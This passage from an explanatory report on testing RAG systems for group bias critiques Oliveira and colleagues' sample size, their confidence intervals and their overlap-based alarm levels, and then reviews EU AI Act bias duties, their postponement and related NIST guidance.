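Oliveira and colleagues chose 100 texts because they expected a margin of about 2 points and thought a narrower one would not justify testing more texts. They mention dependence between observations as a threat to their conclusions, but answer that their statistical tests suit paired data. Pairing accounts for the link between an original text and its altered version, but not for the link between the 21 pairs that share the same original.

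Some of their findings still hold after the correction. With the same assumed correlation, Mistral's rate of changed answers is 18% ± 3.7 points and Llama's is 30% ± 4.4 points, so the ranges don't overlap.

A tester with the full data doesn't have to guess ρ. A program can draw 100 texts at random, allowing repeats and keeping all 21 variants of each, and recalculate the rate. After a few thousand rounds, the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates shows the uncertainty. If many of the council's 400 questions concern the same rule, the program should draw rules instead of questions.

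### An alarm based on overlap

Oliveira and colleagues propose an automatic check that compares the passages retrieved with and without a group term, using the same overlap measure as their Wikipedia test. An overlap of 0.50 or more is green, 0.30 to 0.50 is yellow and calls for manual inspection, and anything below 0.30 is red and calls for immediate investigation.

The check requires only two searches and a count, with no answers to generate or grade, so a team could run it after every software update.

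The levels are easier to judge as counts of shared passages. Two lists of five score 0.67 (green) if they share four passages, 0.43 (yellow) if they share three and 0.25 (red) if they share two. These counts change with the length of the lists. A list of four can have one passage replaced and stay green, while a list of ten can have three replaced.

Nobody appears to have tested these levels against harm. Oliveira and colleagues link the red level to their own result for racial terms, and they acknowledge that nobody has validated their monitoring advice in an industrial deployment. Their Wikipedia results are not encouraging, because age terms were green on average yet changed more than half of each generator's answers. For Llama, the share of changed answers was almost the same for age (green) as for race (red).

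The medical study by Ji and colleagues is another reason for caution, because both of its retrievers would have been rated green, yet the one with the higher overlap had the larger accuracy gap between groups.

For example, in the council's log, the overlap was 0.67 with both "I am Black" and "I am busy", but only the first search lost the passage with the deadline. The opposite error is also possible. A retriever could replace all five passages with five others that contain the same rule, which would turn the test red without harming anyone.

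The overlap is still useful for choosing which log entries to read first. It can also reveal a sudden change after an update, if the team compares it with the system's earlier figures and with the figure for a neutral phrase. Before using it to block or approve a release, the team should grade a sample of answers at each level and check that harmful ones are more common at the red level.

### What law and official guidance require

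European law is moving towards compulsory bias checks on some whole systems, but the main rules do not apply yet. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those connected with products already covered by EU safety rules.

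The Act requires the providers of high-risk systems to detect, prevent and correct bias that could endanger health, restrict fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. This duty applies to the whole system, not only the language model inside it. Whether it would cover the council's assistant depends on what the assistant is used for. One that helps officials decide claims is more likely to count as high-risk than one that only explains the rules.

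The 2026 regulation also recognises that the organisation using a system can introduce bias. This can happen with RAG when, for example, a council buys a tested assistant and then connects it to documents the seller has never seen. The new Article 4a allows these organisations to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, but it expressly creates no obligation for them to look for it.

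To use the permission, the tester must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once the bias has been corrected. Invented questions like the council's avoid most of these problems, but logs of real users' questions may not.

A significant design change can also end a high-risk system's exemption from European Union rules, which covers systems already on the market before those rules apply. The EU's explanation of the exemption gives no examples of significant changes, so it is unclear whether a new embedder would count.

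In the United States, NIST's guidance on generative AI addresses the whole pipeline more directly, but it is voluntary. When a process produces categories or numbers, such as approved and rejected claims, the guidance recommends applying fairness measures "to the pipeline or business outcome". It also recommends testing in real-world conditions, because controlled tests may miss some problems.

Two newer NIST drafts divide testing in a similar way. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* covers automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) sets out a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals and a system's real-world effects. The second is closer to what a RAG operator needs, though it is a general method, not a bias test. Public comments on it closed on 6 October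 2026.

The older framework behind this guidance, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), is under revision. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion, among other subjects. It is not yet clear whether the advice on bias testing will also change.
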